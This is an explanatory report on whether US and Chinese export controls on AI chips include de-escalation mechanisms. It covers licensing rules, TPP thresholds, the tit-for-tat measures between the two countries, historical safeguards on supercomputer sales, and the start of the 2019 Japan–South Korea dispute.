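# De-escalation mechanisms in export controls on AI compute

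## What the controls are and what would count as de-escalation

Export controls on AI compute are government rules that restrict sales abroad of the specialised chips, servers and data centres used to train and run AI models, and of the computing power they supply. The United States has had such rules since October 2022, aimed mainly at China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes them and decides on licence applications. China runs its own export controls through its Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM), which since 2023 has restricted exports of minerals needed to make chips.

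A de-escalation mechanism is a rule or agreed procedure by which governments loosen, pause or cap restrictions to reduce a dispute between states. A single government usually writes an export control and can change it without anyone else's agreement, so the controls may not include such a mechanism. Finding out whether they do requires understanding how they work.

### From chip to licence

An American company that wants to sell servers full of AI chips to a customer in Shanghai starts by classifying them under the Bureau of Industry and Security's list of controlled goods. Advanced chips fall under code 3A090 if their performance passes set limits, and computers that contain such chips fall under 4A090. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which revised the original 2022 rule, also added matching sub-entries to nine other codes, so a seller cannot argue that putting a chip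 in a server makes it a different item.

The code and the destination together decide whether the seller needs a licence. Advanced chips need one to go to China, which is in the group of countries under US arms embargo that the regulations call D:5. Since November 2023 the requirement has also covered buyers elsewhere if they or their ultimate parent are headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau, so a sale to a Chinese company's data centre in Frankfurt needs a licence too. BIS has since confirmed that it still enforces the 2023 requirement, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items*. On 19 November 2026 the agency added licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, citing the risk that chips sold there would end up in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule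 Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

A "licence exception" is a standing permission to make a defined kind of export without an individual licence. ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022) lists only three for goods that came under control in October 2022. They cover servicing and replacement parts, certain government shipments, and certain software and technology. A year later BIS created another, Notified Advanced Computing, under which a seller of certain chips tells the agency about a shipment beforehand and waits to hear whether it objects.

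If no exception fits, the seller applies for a licence, and the outcome depends heavily on the review policy. Under a presumption of approval, the applicant can expect approval. Under case-by-case review, officials judge each application on its merits. Under a presumption of denial, they refuse unless the applicant shows why they should not. Advanced chips bound for China faced a presumption of denial from October 2022 until January 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved Nvidia's H200 chip, its equivalents and weaker chips to case-by-case review. The revision changed how officials review applications for these chips, but sellers still need a licence.

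Separate controls apply to lists of named parties. The best known is the Entity List, which requires a licence to sell controlled goods to particular foreign companies and institutions. A chip too weak to need a licence for China in general may still need one for a company on the list.

The last control is the foreign direct product rule, which extends US law to goods made in other countries with US technology. The US turned to it against Chinese companies after an earlier restriction on Huawei fell short. When the first Trump administration put Huawei on the Entity List in 2019, suppliers replied that goods shipped from outside the United States were not US exports, The Wire China reports. In 2020 the administration therefore used the rule to cover goods made anywhere, as long as their production relied on American inputs or know-how. That brought in TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes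 most advanced chips, including Nvidia's. BIS kept the worldwide version for advanced chips in November 2026, and a foreign-made chip covered by it stays under US control even after being built into a foreign-made server, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The rule also leaves the power to relax these controls with Washington, because Taipei cannot authorize a Taiwanese factory's sale to a Chinese buyer if that sale needs US permission.

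### Total processing performance

BIS measures a chip's computing power by its total processing performance, or TPP. The measure is the number of operations the chip can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of those operations (how many binary digits each number has):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length

Nvidia rates the H200 at about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, and 989 × 16 = 15,824. On 8-bit numbers the chip runs twice as fast, at about 1,979 trillion, and 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. The H200's TPP is therefore about 15,800 either way. BIS multiplies by bit length so that a manufacturer cannot change the score by quoting a different kind of arithmetic. Nvidia often advertises figures twice as high, which assume that the chip can skip half the numbers because they are zeros, but BIS does not count that shortcut. The Vanguard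 USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) relays a roughly consistent estimate from TechCrunch that 12,000,000 TPP equals about 750 H100 or H200 chips, or 16,000 each.

A chip falls into the strictest class, 3A090.a, if its TPP is at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 if it also has enough performance per unit of chip area. The H200's TPP is more than three times the 4,800 threshold. Since January 2026, BIS has been willing to consider sales to China case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200's TPP is well below that ceiling.

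Fixed thresholds encourage companies to design chips that fall just below them. Nvidia's older A100 has a TPP of 4,992, slightly above the threshold of 4,800. The 2022 rule controlled such a chip only if it also exchanged data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more, so Nvidia released the A800, which calculated as fast as the A100 but exchanged data more slowly. In October 2023 BIS dropped the data-rate condition, which brought the A800 and its newer counterpart, the H800, under control.

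### Moves and countermoves, 2022 to 2024

In August 2022 US officials privately told Nvidia that it needed licences to sell the A100 and H100 to China. The public rule followed on 7 October and covered advanced chips, the computers that contain them, and equipment for making advanced chips. On 12 December China requested consultations with the United States at the World Trade Organization, the first step in a WTO case. The following month the Netherlands and Japan, whose companies make much of the world's chipmaking equipment, agreed to adopt similar controls.

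China responded in kind on 3 July 2023, when MOFCOM announced that exporters of gallium and germanium would need licences from 1 August. Both metals are used in semiconductors, and China produces most of the world's supply. The licensing requirement applied to exports to all countries. On 17 October 2023 BIS released its revised rules, which included the new performance thresholds and the headquarters test. Three days later China announced export licensing for some kinds of graphite.

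The sharpest exchange came in December 2024. On 2 December the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) placed controls on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips depend on, and added two more foreign direct product rules. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* describes these changes. BIS published them three days later as *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), together with additions to the Entity List. On 3 December, the day after the American measures took effect, MOFCOM announced that in principle it would no longer permit exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. It suspended this ban under the 2025 truce.

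The Wire China describes this sequence as a tit-for-tat cycle that the October 2022 controls set off. Triolo, in *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework*, argues that American pressure forced Beijing to get serious about a mineral control regime that had been in the making since 2022. The evidence of retaliation is strong for December 2024, when the Chinese measure came one day after the US one and named the United States. It is weaker for July 2023, when the Chinese measure came nine months after the first US rule. Neither government made an offer in either case. BIS gave reasons for its rules but named no step Beijing could take to get them lifted, and MOFCOM's ban set no terms for Washington.

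### Denial and bargaining

A government can impose a control for two different purposes. One is denial, which means keeping a capability from a rival whatever the rival does. The other is bargaining, where the government uses the control as pressure that it will lift in return for something else.

US officials have mostly justified the chip controls as a way to deny China technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote in 2023 that it was restricting China's ability to obtain technologies that would modernise its military in ways that threaten the United States and its allies. A later press release from the bureau described the aim as restricting China's ability both to buy advanced chips and to make them. Three weeks before the first rule, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said that staying a couple of generations ahead of China was no longer enough and that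 "we must maintain as large of a lead as possible." He later told The Wire China that strong controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment "should not be up for negotiation."

In July 2025, after the Trump administration had agreed to let Nvidia resume sales of its H20 chip to China, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a television interview that the United States had used the H20 restriction as a bargaining chip in its trade talks with China. Larkin, a former US export control attaché in Beijing, writes in *Escalate or Stabilize?* that using export controls for leverage had become central to the two countries' talks, though so far at a transactional level and not as part of a broader change of policy.

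The two purposes do not divide neatly by administration, or even by department. When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tightened the rules on remote access to chips in November 2026, it gave denial as the reason, saying that nobody should get round existing restrictions by renting computing power in third countries. Yet its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) attributes the text of the rule to the Treasury and the National Security Council, and Treasury Secretary Bessent had led the 2025 talks with China.

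The purpose matters because a control that exists only to deny access has no natural condition for its removal. Such a control could become pointless if China learned to make equally good chips at home, but the control is meant to delay exactly that. A chip might become so old that nobody minds who has it, but this depends on the speed of American engineering. The two countries might also stop being rivals, but a delegation can't offer that in a negotiation. China could not quickly trade any of these changes for a licence.

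Sullivan's change of wording, from staying two generations ahead to keeping the largest possible lead, removed even a slow way out of the controls. Under the first policy, the limit rises automatically because each new American chip makes an older one safe to sell, but the second never requires it to rise. Triolo, a critic of the controls, considers this change the central mistake and favours a clear sliding scale with guardrails. The January 2026 rule looks like a partial return to a sliding scale, since it opened case-by-case review for the H200 but not for the newer chips above the ceiling. But a sliding scale follows Nvidia's product cycle, so it would move at the same pace whether Beijing was friendly or hostile.

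Because the stated worry is military use, denial could in principle be made conditional, with relief granted on proof that a chip serves only civilian work. China could meet that condition, but verifying it would require checking what the chip computes and where the results go, as well as where the chip is. The Bureau of Industry and Security reasoned in 2023 that AI models trained on advanced chips can help to improve the design and use of weapons and surveillance systems, and a model trained in a commercial data centre can be moved elsewhere. The condition would therefore be only as reliable as the checks.

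A control is useful in bargaining only if it hurts the other side and the other side believes that the government that imposed it will lift it. Each time a government trades a control away, it has a harder time maintaining that the remaining ones are based on security and are not negotiable. But a government that insists its controls are never negotiable will have trouble winning concessions in exchange for them.

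### Relief and de-escalation

Relief is any loosening of a control for a buyer or a seller, and much of it does not reduce the dispute between states. For example, the eCFR's *Regional stability*, the section of US regulations that holds most of the licensing policy for advanced chips, exempts certain foreign-made chipmaking equipment from the US licence requirement for China if the seller ships it from a country with "equivalent" controls. A country's controls are equivalent if it has put the item on its own control list and reviews applications in the same way as the US. The foreign toolmaker avoids applying for a US licence, but the Chinese buyer is still refused, now by the other country's government, so the dispute between the US and China is unchanged.

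The classic model of de-escalation comes from the American psychologist Charles Osgood. His *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962) sets out a scheme for two powers that do not trust each other enough to negotiate. One side announces a small concession, says that it is part of a deliberate policy of reducing tension, and invites the other to respond however it chooses. It then carries out the concession on schedule, whether or not the other side has promised anything, and in a form the other side can verify. If the other side responds in kind, the next step is larger. If the other side takes advantage, the first side responds firmly, but only as much as needed, and remains open to further cooperation. No step may be so large that the side taking it can no longer defend itself.

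Chip controls fit this scheme badly in one respect, because a government can reinstate a suspended rule but cannot easily take back chips that buyers have already received. BIS made a related point in 2023 when it defended the sudden start of the 2022 controls, saying that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to acquire key equipment and stockpile parts. A temporary pause in a control would give buyers the same opportunity, and announcing the pause would give them notice. So a cautious government following Osgood would have to limit quantities during the pause, or begin with a concession that is easier to reverse than a delivery of hardware.

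Research on economic sanctions gives another reason not to expect a neat exchange. In a 2004 article on how long sanctions last, Fiona McGillivray and Allan Stam found that sanctions were markedly more likely to end after a change of leader in a non-democratic state, but not after one in a democracy. Sanctions often end because a new leader has taken over, even though the target has not done what they were meant to make it do. This finding is only a limited guide to chip controls, because sanctions usually come with a demand, which a pure denial control does not, and because the turn towards bargaining in the chip dispute followed a change of president in the democracy.

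### Five questions

Five questions help to tell a working mechanism from a one-off favour.

1. Is the mechanism written into the rule, or does it depend on somebody's decision at the time?
2. Who can trigger it: the government that imposed the control, the company that wants relief, or the government on the other side?
3. Whose conduct does it depend on?
4. How does anyone check that the conditions hold?
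5. What happens if the arrangement lapses, or if one side breaks it?

The clause on equivalent controls does fairly well on these criteria. It is written into the regulation, and a foreign government triggers it by adopting matching controls. A seller who is unsure whether a country qualifies can ask BIS for an advisory opinion. If the country drops its controls, the US licence requirement returns without any new decision. So US regulators know how to write relief that responds to another government's conduct, and have done so for allies.

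### What US regulations offer

US regulations offer sellers licence exceptions and the review policies already described. A company on the Entity List can petition for removal, and a committee of officials from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, sometimes with the Treasury, decides. The committee adds names by majority vote but removes them only by unanimous vote, so a single department can keep a company on the list. The company's government has no formal part in the petition.

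A few controls have an expiry date. Under the eCFR text, BIS can place a new technology that appears nowhere else on its list under a temporary code for one year. If the agency has not moved it to a permanent code by then, the control lapses. BIS can extend the period twice, a year at a time, if the United States has asked the relevant multilateral bodies to adopt the control too. Export controls can therefore end by default, though the codes for AI chips have no expiry date.

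Like the equivalent-controls clause, several other provisions make relief depend on a foreign government. In a rule on semiconductor, quantum and 3D-printing items, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) created a licence exception for countries that had put equivalent technical controls in place. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a worldwide licensing scheme that BIS never enforced, gave most countries a quota of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027 (about 50,000 H200s) and allowed up to double that for some countries that gave assurances to the US government. BIS rescinded the scheme in a November 2026 rule. Under that rule, officials will weigh how effective export controls are in each of the five newly covered countries and how well each country works with BIS on enforcement, according to the National Law Review.

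Each of these clauses rewards a government for helping to restrict China, and none offers China's own government anything for its conduct. The January 2026 rule on the H200 comes closest to a concession, but its conditions apply to other parties, so the Chinese government can neither meet nor breach them. The exporter must show that American customers will not face shortages, the buyer must screen its users, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips. The Chinese government's conduct can affect the lists of companies, because BIS officials need its permission to inspect sites in China.

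## Supercomputers sold under supervision, 1980s to 2000s

Western governments restricted exports of powerful computers long before AI chips existed. They sometimes allowed a sale to a buyer they distrusted, on condition that outsiders could watch how the buyer used the computer. A few of these sales also required promises from the buyer's government, which makes them the closest precedent for export controls that are eased depending on the other side's conduct.

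### CoCom and its exceptions

From 1950 to 1994, the United States and its allies coordinated their controls on exports to the Soviet bloc and China through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), which met in Paris. CoCom was not based on a treaty, and perhaps not on any written agreement, according to *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, a chapter of the 1979 study *Technology and East-West Trade*. Members followed rules they had adopted unanimously, but CoCom could not enforce them. It began with seven members and had fifteen by 1953, including Japan and West Germany.

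CoCom kept one list for munitions, one for atomic energy and one for industrial goods that also had military uses, such as computers. Members agreed not to sell the most sensitive industrial goods to communist countries without an exception. They could sell others in limited quantities, or freely if they monitored how the buyer used them.

A company that wanted an exception asked its own government. If the government supported the sale, it took the request to Paris, where delegates met every week and had to agree unanimously. By January 1985, the sale of any computer with a "processing data rate" of 48 million or more needed approval from all fifteen members, as Tech Insider's *Commerce Dept. Will Strengthen Monitoring of Computer Exports* explains. Pentagon officials called the 48 million figure a red line, while Commerce officials preferred to call it an informal threshold that brought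 closer scrutiny.

Despite the veto, members approved many exceptions, including 1,035 in 1978. The United States argued for the strictest lists but made about half of the successful requests, probably because its companies led the world in computers.

Members also tightened and loosened the procedure as relations changed. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, Washington persuaded its allies to stop granting exceptions for sales of embargoed goods to the Soviets, according to the National Academies' *An Assessment of the Multilateral Export Control System*. In 1985 CoCom approved faster handling of requests to sell to China. The National Academies panel wrote that changes in China's foreign and domestic policy since the Cultural Revolution had greatly altered how much risk the West saw in such sales. By 1992 Washington wanted to end China's preferential treatment, known as the "Green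 Line", by treating the former Soviet republics better, according to a 1992 background note by Britain's Foreign and Commonwealth Office.

CoCom had a written procedure for relaxing its controls, and its members used it in response to what rival governments did. But the Soviet Union and China were not members and could not apply for an exception. US officials judged individual requests by the item, the buyer, the intended use and whether the item was available elsewhere. These criteria did not list steps a rival government could take to earn better treatment.

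The veto also slowed the easing of controls. The National Academies panel thought unanimity made sense for adding an item to the list but not for removing one. It reasoned that a single objector could keep a control in place after the other members had stopped believing in it, and that those members might then stop enforcing it. The panel suggested that some items drop off the list at the next review unless members agreed to keep them.

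The Wassenaar Arrangement, which replaced CoCom in 1996, includes Russia and gives no member a veto over another's sales. Members still need consensus to change the common list, but each government decides on its own licences and tells the others about certain exports. Consensus has been hard to reach, and some policymakers now want the United States to work with smaller groups of like-minded states, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Export Controls—International Coordination*. Because no member has a veto, a government can ease its own controls quickly but cannot stop an ally from selling. The foreign direct product rule gives the United States, but not its allies, much of that power back.

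### A supervisor in the computer room

Cray Research, an American company, began selling supercomputers in the mid-1970s, and Japanese companies could make them by the early 1980s. *U.S. Export Control Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector* (Johnston, 1998) describes the Supercomputer Safeguard Plan that the two countries negotiated in 1984 for sales to anywhere except the United States, Japan and Canada. Each government ran its own system. American manufacturers negotiated conditions with a group of agencies led by the Commerce Department, and complained that Japan enforced its guidelines less strictly. In August 1985, officials met to discuss safeguards for supercomputers inside the United States as well. The declassified record of that meeting, the State Department's *Domestic Safeguards for Supercomputers* (1985), mentions an international regime that already barred nationals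 of CoCom's target countries from using the machines.

Johnston judges that this system worked until the mid or late 1980s. Early supercomputers were large, manufacturers built few of them, and buyers needed the manufacturer's help for years, so it was difficult to acquire and run one secretly. Only two supplier countries had to agree, which also helped.

The Federal Register's *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (1996) contains a detailed menu of safeguards from which US officials chose the conditions for each licence. The buyer first signed a safeguard plan and its government's export control authorities certified it. The plan could then require the following:

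- **Staff.** The manufacturer's representatives worked at the site or stayed on call, and guided the buyer's security staff. They had to be present when the staff opened accounts or assigned passwords, and only they could see the source code of the operating system.
- **Programs.** Users could write and test programs with limited computing resources. To use the whole machine, they had to run a program that the security staff and the manufacturer's representatives had certified, and they could not change it afterwards.
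- **Logs.** The security staff checked usage logs every day and kept them for at least a year. They could stop a program in the middle of a run and inspect its output.
- **Access.** Nobody could connect the machine to an outside network without US permission, and remote terminals generally needed permission too. Nationals of seven countries, including Iran, Iraq and North Korea, could not have passwords, and nobody could run work for them.
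- **Inspection.** An independent consultant audited the site every quarter at the buyer's expense. US officials or the manufacturer could also inspect it at short notice at least once a year.

The system also recorded how each certified program ran, so inspectors could build a statistical profile of it. Profiling suits a weather centre because it runs much the same forecasting code every day, so an unfamiliar calculation would stand out.

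The manufacturer did all the maintenance and kept as few spare parts on site as possible. If the buyer broke the rules, US officials could refuse licences for more parts. This gave them some power over the buyer after delivery, which they would not have had if the machine could run without outside help.

The safeguard plan requirement outlasted the machines it was written for, but became less strict. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Security Safeguard Plans (SSPs)*, from the 2000s, describes a standard plan under which most commercial buyers only had to sign a certificate. The full plan banned work on nuclear explosives and certain missiles, and required buyers to keep logs for two years. The August 2026 copy of US regulations on CustomsMobile still includes a safeguard plan requirement for high-performance computers.

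### India's two Crays

India wanted a supercomputer to forecast the monsoon. In December 1986, after a year of deadlock, American and Indian negotiators tentatively agreed on safeguards for a $15 million machine. The sale would be the first of such sensitive technology to a non-Western country, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Planned sale of US computer to India points up snags in relations*.

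In October 1987 the US ambassador and India's foreign secretary signed two agreements, one for the sale and one setting guidelines for later computer exports. The Los Angeles Times' *India Gets OK to Buy Advanced U.S. Computer* reported that the signing set a better tone for Prime Minister Rajiv Gandhi's visit to Washington that month, after American arms sales to Pakistan had strained relations. The agreements come closer to a de-escalation mechanism than anything in CoCom, because the buyer's government negotiated the conditions and accepted obligations. However, the sale did not resolve the separate dispute over Pakistan.

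The Cray X-MP went to the national weather forecasting centre in New Delhi. *Fray over Cray* (Martin and Raghuram, 1996) describes how the United States kept it under direct American security until 1994 and barred its use for space and nuclear research. The best evidence that the safeguards worked is a May 1992 Times of India report that staff had turned away scientists who wanted the machine for "urgent calculations" on a combat aircraft and surface-to-surface missiles. The journalist Stuart Auerbach relayed this report in a 1993 article, reprinted in *Delayed delivery obsoleted a Cray XMP-EA SN1205 before delivery* (2021). Cray cited the Indian press coverage as proof that buyers could not divert its machines.

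Cray had a commercial reason to say so, and the story shows only that the centre refused people who asked openly, not what the authorised users ran. Checking that would have required the logs and the program inspections, but in Auerbach's account Cray relied on the newspaper coverage.

A second sale failed. Cray built a $10 million machine for the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore. The 1987 guidelines did not require Washington to reach a decision, and the first Bush administration argued for two years about how to prevent the machine's use in designing nuclear weapons or missiles. India gave up in December 1992, and Cray used the machine to test spare parts.

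Meanwhile India had spent $10 million on its own supercomputer, the Param, which linked up to 256 small, readily available computers. Auerbach reports that the latest Param was 28 times as powerful as the Cray that India had agreed to buy, although far weaker than Cray's best. It cost $350,000, and two of its fourteen buyers were research institutes in Russia. Gary Milhollin of the Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control, which campaigned against such exports, said that India's need to build its own machine vindicated the American policy. Cray's director of international trade affairs said the American government had created a competitor.

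Milhollin's argument would be stronger if the Param had been much worse than the Cray on offer. Linked machines of that period often ran real programs well below their theoretical speed, so the figure of 28 probably overstates the Param's performance. Even so, India could use it for nuclear work without the supervision that the United States would have had under a sale. According to the Wisconsin Project's *Made in America?*, IBM installed a supercomputer at the same Bangalore institute in 1994 and upgraded it twice in 1997.

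Officials had the same argument over a Cray supercomputer for Israeli university scientists. The Wisconsin Project's *Israel Gets High-Speed Computers* reports that the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency at first opposed the sale, while Commerce and State supported it. Cray, the manufacturer, thought a bomb designer would not want to reveal data over an open network. One official who opposed the sale replied that "safeguards are impossible with such wide access." The Energy Department then switched its vote to support the Cray sale but opposed some smaller machines in the same deal, because scientists working on a bomb would be less likely to get caught using a small computer of their own.

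### Why the thresholds rose

Officials used performance thresholds to decide which computers needed a licence or safeguards. From the early 1990s they measured performance in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Earlier rules used millions of floating-point operations per second (MFLOPS), which count only one kind of arithmetic, so the two sets of numbers are not directly comparable.

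| Date | Threshold | What it decided |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 160 MFLOPS | Which machines were supercomputers under US trade law |
| 1990 | 100, 150 or 300 MFLOPS, depending on the country | Which machines were supercomputers under Commerce Department rules |
| By early 1993 | 195 MTOPS | Which exports needed safeguards under the US–Japan regime |
| Autumn 1993 | 2,000 MTOPS | Which machines were supercomputers under US rules |
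| January 1996 | 2,000 MTOPS for military buyers, 7,000 for civilian ones | Which sales to China, Russia, India and other "Tier 3" countries needed a licence |
| July 1999 | 12,300 MTOPS for civilian buyers at once, 6,500 for military ones six months later | The same |
| March 2002 | 85,000 MTOPS | Which sales to Tier 3 countries exporters had to report under the rules on post-shipment checks |

For comparison, 7,000 MTOPS is seven billion operations a second. One Nvidia H200 performs more than 100,000 times as many, though on shorter numbers.

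The 1996 rule divided countries into four tiers. Western Europe, Japan and a few other allies could buy any computer without a licence. Tier 2, which included South Korea and Poland, could buy machines of up to 10,000 MTOPS. Tier 3 had the limits in the table. Tier 4 consisted of seven countries that the United States accused of supporting terrorism, and it would generally refuse sales to them. In 2001 the government merged Tier 2 into Tier 1, as the Federal Register's *Implementation of Presidential Announcement of January 10, 2001* (2001) records. In 2006 it replaced MTOPS with a new formula, Adjusted Peak Performance, under the Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006).

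The administration set the 1996 limits for a technical reason. It expected computers of up to 7,000 MTOPS to become widely available within two years, and it had found many strategic uses for machines of 10,000 MTOPS and above. Ordinary processors were improving quickly, and buyers could link several together. Johnston quotes an industry complaint that people could assemble mid-range workstations into supercomputers like "a Lego set". A Stanford study of the period, *Building on the Basics*, concluded that governments could not effectively control exports of certain computers.

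The General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, was less convinced. In 1998 GAO's *Export Controls* found that subsidiaries of American companies dominated the overseas market and had to obey US controls. American manufacturers reported losing no sales to foreign competitors in Tier 3 countries. In later testimony published by the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, GAO added that officials had relaxed controls based on what manufacturers said they would soon mass-produce, without waiting for actual sales. In November 1999, GAO found that the president's report to Congress on raising the thresholds that July did not assess how military use of the newly decontrolled computers would affect US security.

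These threshold increases eased restrictions on Chinese and Russian buyers, but there is little reason to call them de-escalation. The United States officially justified them by the state of the market and asked for nothing in return. The July 1999 increase came less than two months after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, when relations were very bad. Like the sliding scale for AI chips, the thresholds rose with the industry's progress.

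The rises were also not simply an admission that the controls had stopped working. If GAO was right about foreign competition, the controls still kept some computers from Tier 3 buyers, and the administration gave them up mainly to benefit American manufacturers. If the administration was right, it gave up little control that it could have kept. Either way, a rise that had already been announced would make a poor concession in a negotiation, because the other side would get it without doing anything.

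Other parts of the system did respond to governments' actions. The 2006 rule moved Bulgaria, a former Soviet ally that had joined NATO two years earlier, from Tier 3 to Tier 1. After India tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, the United States imposed sanctions, and its agencies objected to most of the computer sales to India they reviewed afterward.

### The visits that Congress required

In 1997 it emerged that American companies had sold, without licences, several high performance computers to Russian nuclear weapons laboratories and one or more to a military buyer in China. The 1996 rule had relied on exporters to judge whether a Tier 3 buyer was civilian. Congress responded with a law that made exporters notify the Commerce Department before selling a computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a Tier 3 country. Other agencies then had ten days to object. The law also required officials to check every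 such computer after delivery.

GAO's *Export Controls* (1999) reports that agencies reviewed 938 proposed sales between February 1998 and March 1999 and let 828 proceed without a licence. They required licence applications for 101 others. Commerce approved 16 of these, refused 6 and returned 79 without a decision, which in effect blocked those sales.

Exporters shipped 390 computers in the first year of the law, and Commerce completed visits to check just 104 of them, or 27%. Officials checked 42 of the 82 computers in Israel, 21 of 33 in Russia and 20 of 29 in India, but only 1 of 191 in China.

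China refused inspection visits, citing sovereignty, until June 1998, when its trade ministry and the Commerce Department reached a non-binding arrangement that allowed them under certain conditions. The arrangement did not cover the 105 machines shipped earlier. Another 82 arrived afterwards without the Chinese end-user certificate it required, because US rules did not yet oblige exporters to obtain one. Commerce began requiring the certificate in early 1999, but thought it would be futile to ask to inspect the older machines. The arrangement therefore made inspections possible only for machines sold with the certificate.

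During a visit, an official recorded the computer's serial number and location, and asked who had remote access and why. The official also looked for signs of military involvement, such as security that seemed too strict for a commercial site. Commerce reported that all 104 completed checks were favourable, meaning someone had seen the computer and noticed nothing inconsistent with the terms of sale. One unfinished check found that a distributor had apparently sold two computers to a military buyer in breach of US rules.

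The visits could therefore reveal that a machine had gone to the wrong place, but not what a machine in the right place had calculated. GAO told the Senate that visits "do not verify computer end use," and a GAO report from January 2004 was titled *Post-Shipment Verification Provides Limited Assurance That Dual-Use Items Are Being Properly Used*. The safeguards in the 1996 menu went further because people on site could inspect programs and logs while the machine was running, but few buyers were supervised this way.

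Commerce also warned that it would soon be unable to visit every computer, because machines kept getting faster and cheaper. GAO replied that the department had offered no analysis of when that would happen, and the thresholds rose before the prediction could be tested.

### From one Cray to thousands of chips

AI chips are much harder to supervise than a Cray at a weather centre. Inspectors who visited New Delhi were looking for one large machine that its owner could hardly move or run without the manufacturer. An H200 is a small part that a buyer can resell, and a data centre can run thousands of them without on-site Nvidia engineers. Refusing spare parts would hurt the owner slowly, if at all, because other chips could take over from any that failed.

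AI chips are also sold in far larger numbers than supercomputers were. Fifty thousand H200s, roughly the quota that the AI Diffusion Rule would have given most countries, would fill about 6,250 servers of eight chips each. At the 1998 rate of 104 checks a year, inspecting every server separately would take about 60 years. Inspectors could cover thousands of servers in one visit to a large data centre, but only if the chips stayed there. Proposals for chips that report their own location are meant to solve this problem.

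Renting out chips creates a further difficulty, because the old plans banned most remote access, which is what cloud companies sell. But the standard plan of the 2000s distinguished "computational access", the ability to create, load or run a program, from sending data to an approved program such as a banking system. A licence for AI chips could make a similar distinction, since a customer who sends questions to a finished model has much less control over the chips than one who trains a model on them.

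Logs and user checks transfer well to AI compute, because a cloud company can keep such records without a foreign engineer on site. Certifying programs is a poor fit, because AI developers change their code constantly and a training run for a civilian model may look much like one for a military model.

The Param also shows how buyers can get around performance thresholds. MTOPS limits applied to a whole computer, so India could avoid them by linking small machines that were not under export controls. The TPP limit applies to each chip, and AI companies routinely link thousands of chips. A buyer who cannot get an H200 can combine a larger number of permitted chips, though this takes more electricity and engineering.

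The buyer's government could still certify a safeguard plan for a large data centre, as the 1996 rules envisaged for a supercomputer. This would commit the government to the plan and give inspectors a known site to visit. But the commitment would cover only the chips at that site, so a rival government could honour it while companies elsewhere in the country bought or rented other chips.

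## Two chip supply disputes: Japan and South Korea, and Nexperia

The supervised computer sales eased a restriction for one buyer at a time. In two later disputes over chip supplies, governments withdrew or paused whole restrictions after the other side made a concession. Japan tightened its controls on exports to South Korea in 2019 and took four years to fully reverse the change. In autumn 2025 the Netherlands and China both took measures against the chipmaker Nexperia, and both relented within about seven weeks. Neither dispute was over AI chips. The Japanese controls covered materials for making chips and screens, and Nexperia makes simple chips for cars and household electronics.

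### Japan tightens its controls

In late 2018 South Korea's Supreme Court ordered two Japanese companies, Nippon Steel and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, to compensate Koreans whom they had forced to work during Japan's colonial rule of 1910 to 1945. The companies did not pay, and the Japanese government said the two countries had settled all such claims in 1965, when they established diplomatic relations.

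On 1 July 2019 Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) announced two changes to its export controls, according to the trade journal WorldECR. From 4 July, exporters would need an individual licence each time they sold any of three materials to South Korea. METI also began removing South Korea from its list of trusted destinations, often called the "white list".

The three materials were hydrogen fluoride, which chipmakers use to etch and clean silicon; photoresist, a light-sensitive coating they use to print circuits; and fluorinated polyimide, a film used in flexible screens. Japanese companies dominated the supply. In the first five months of 2019, South Korea bought about 92% of its imported photoresist, 94% of its fluorinated polyimide and 44% of its hydrogen fluoride from Japan, according to South Korean trade figures.

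The new rule still allowed exports, but a Japanese exporter had to apply for every transaction and wait. Before July 2019 it could use a bulk licence, which normally lasted three years and covered any number of shipments. Japan issued its first permit under the new rule in early August. The trade minister, Hiroshige Seko, announced it because Seoul was "unfairly criticizing us by claiming we have implemented an export ban," according to China Daily's *Japan allows 1st export of chemical to S Korea* (2019). By the end of the month Japan had approved two shipments of photoresist and one of hydrogen fluoride, according to Kim (2019), in *Japan OKs 1st shipment of hydrogen fluoride to S. Korea*. Chipmakers worried even while the permits came through, because Japan could now delay any shipment.

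South Korea's removal from the trusted list took effect on 28 August (EY, 2019). Exporters to countries on the list do not need licences for ordinary goods that might also help someone build weapons, so removal potentially affected a wide range of trade. In practice, METI required individual licences only for the three materials, as CISTEC, a Japanese export control centre, confirmed in *On the Revision to the Application of Export Controls Dated August 7* (2019). South Korea took Japan off its own trusted list in September.

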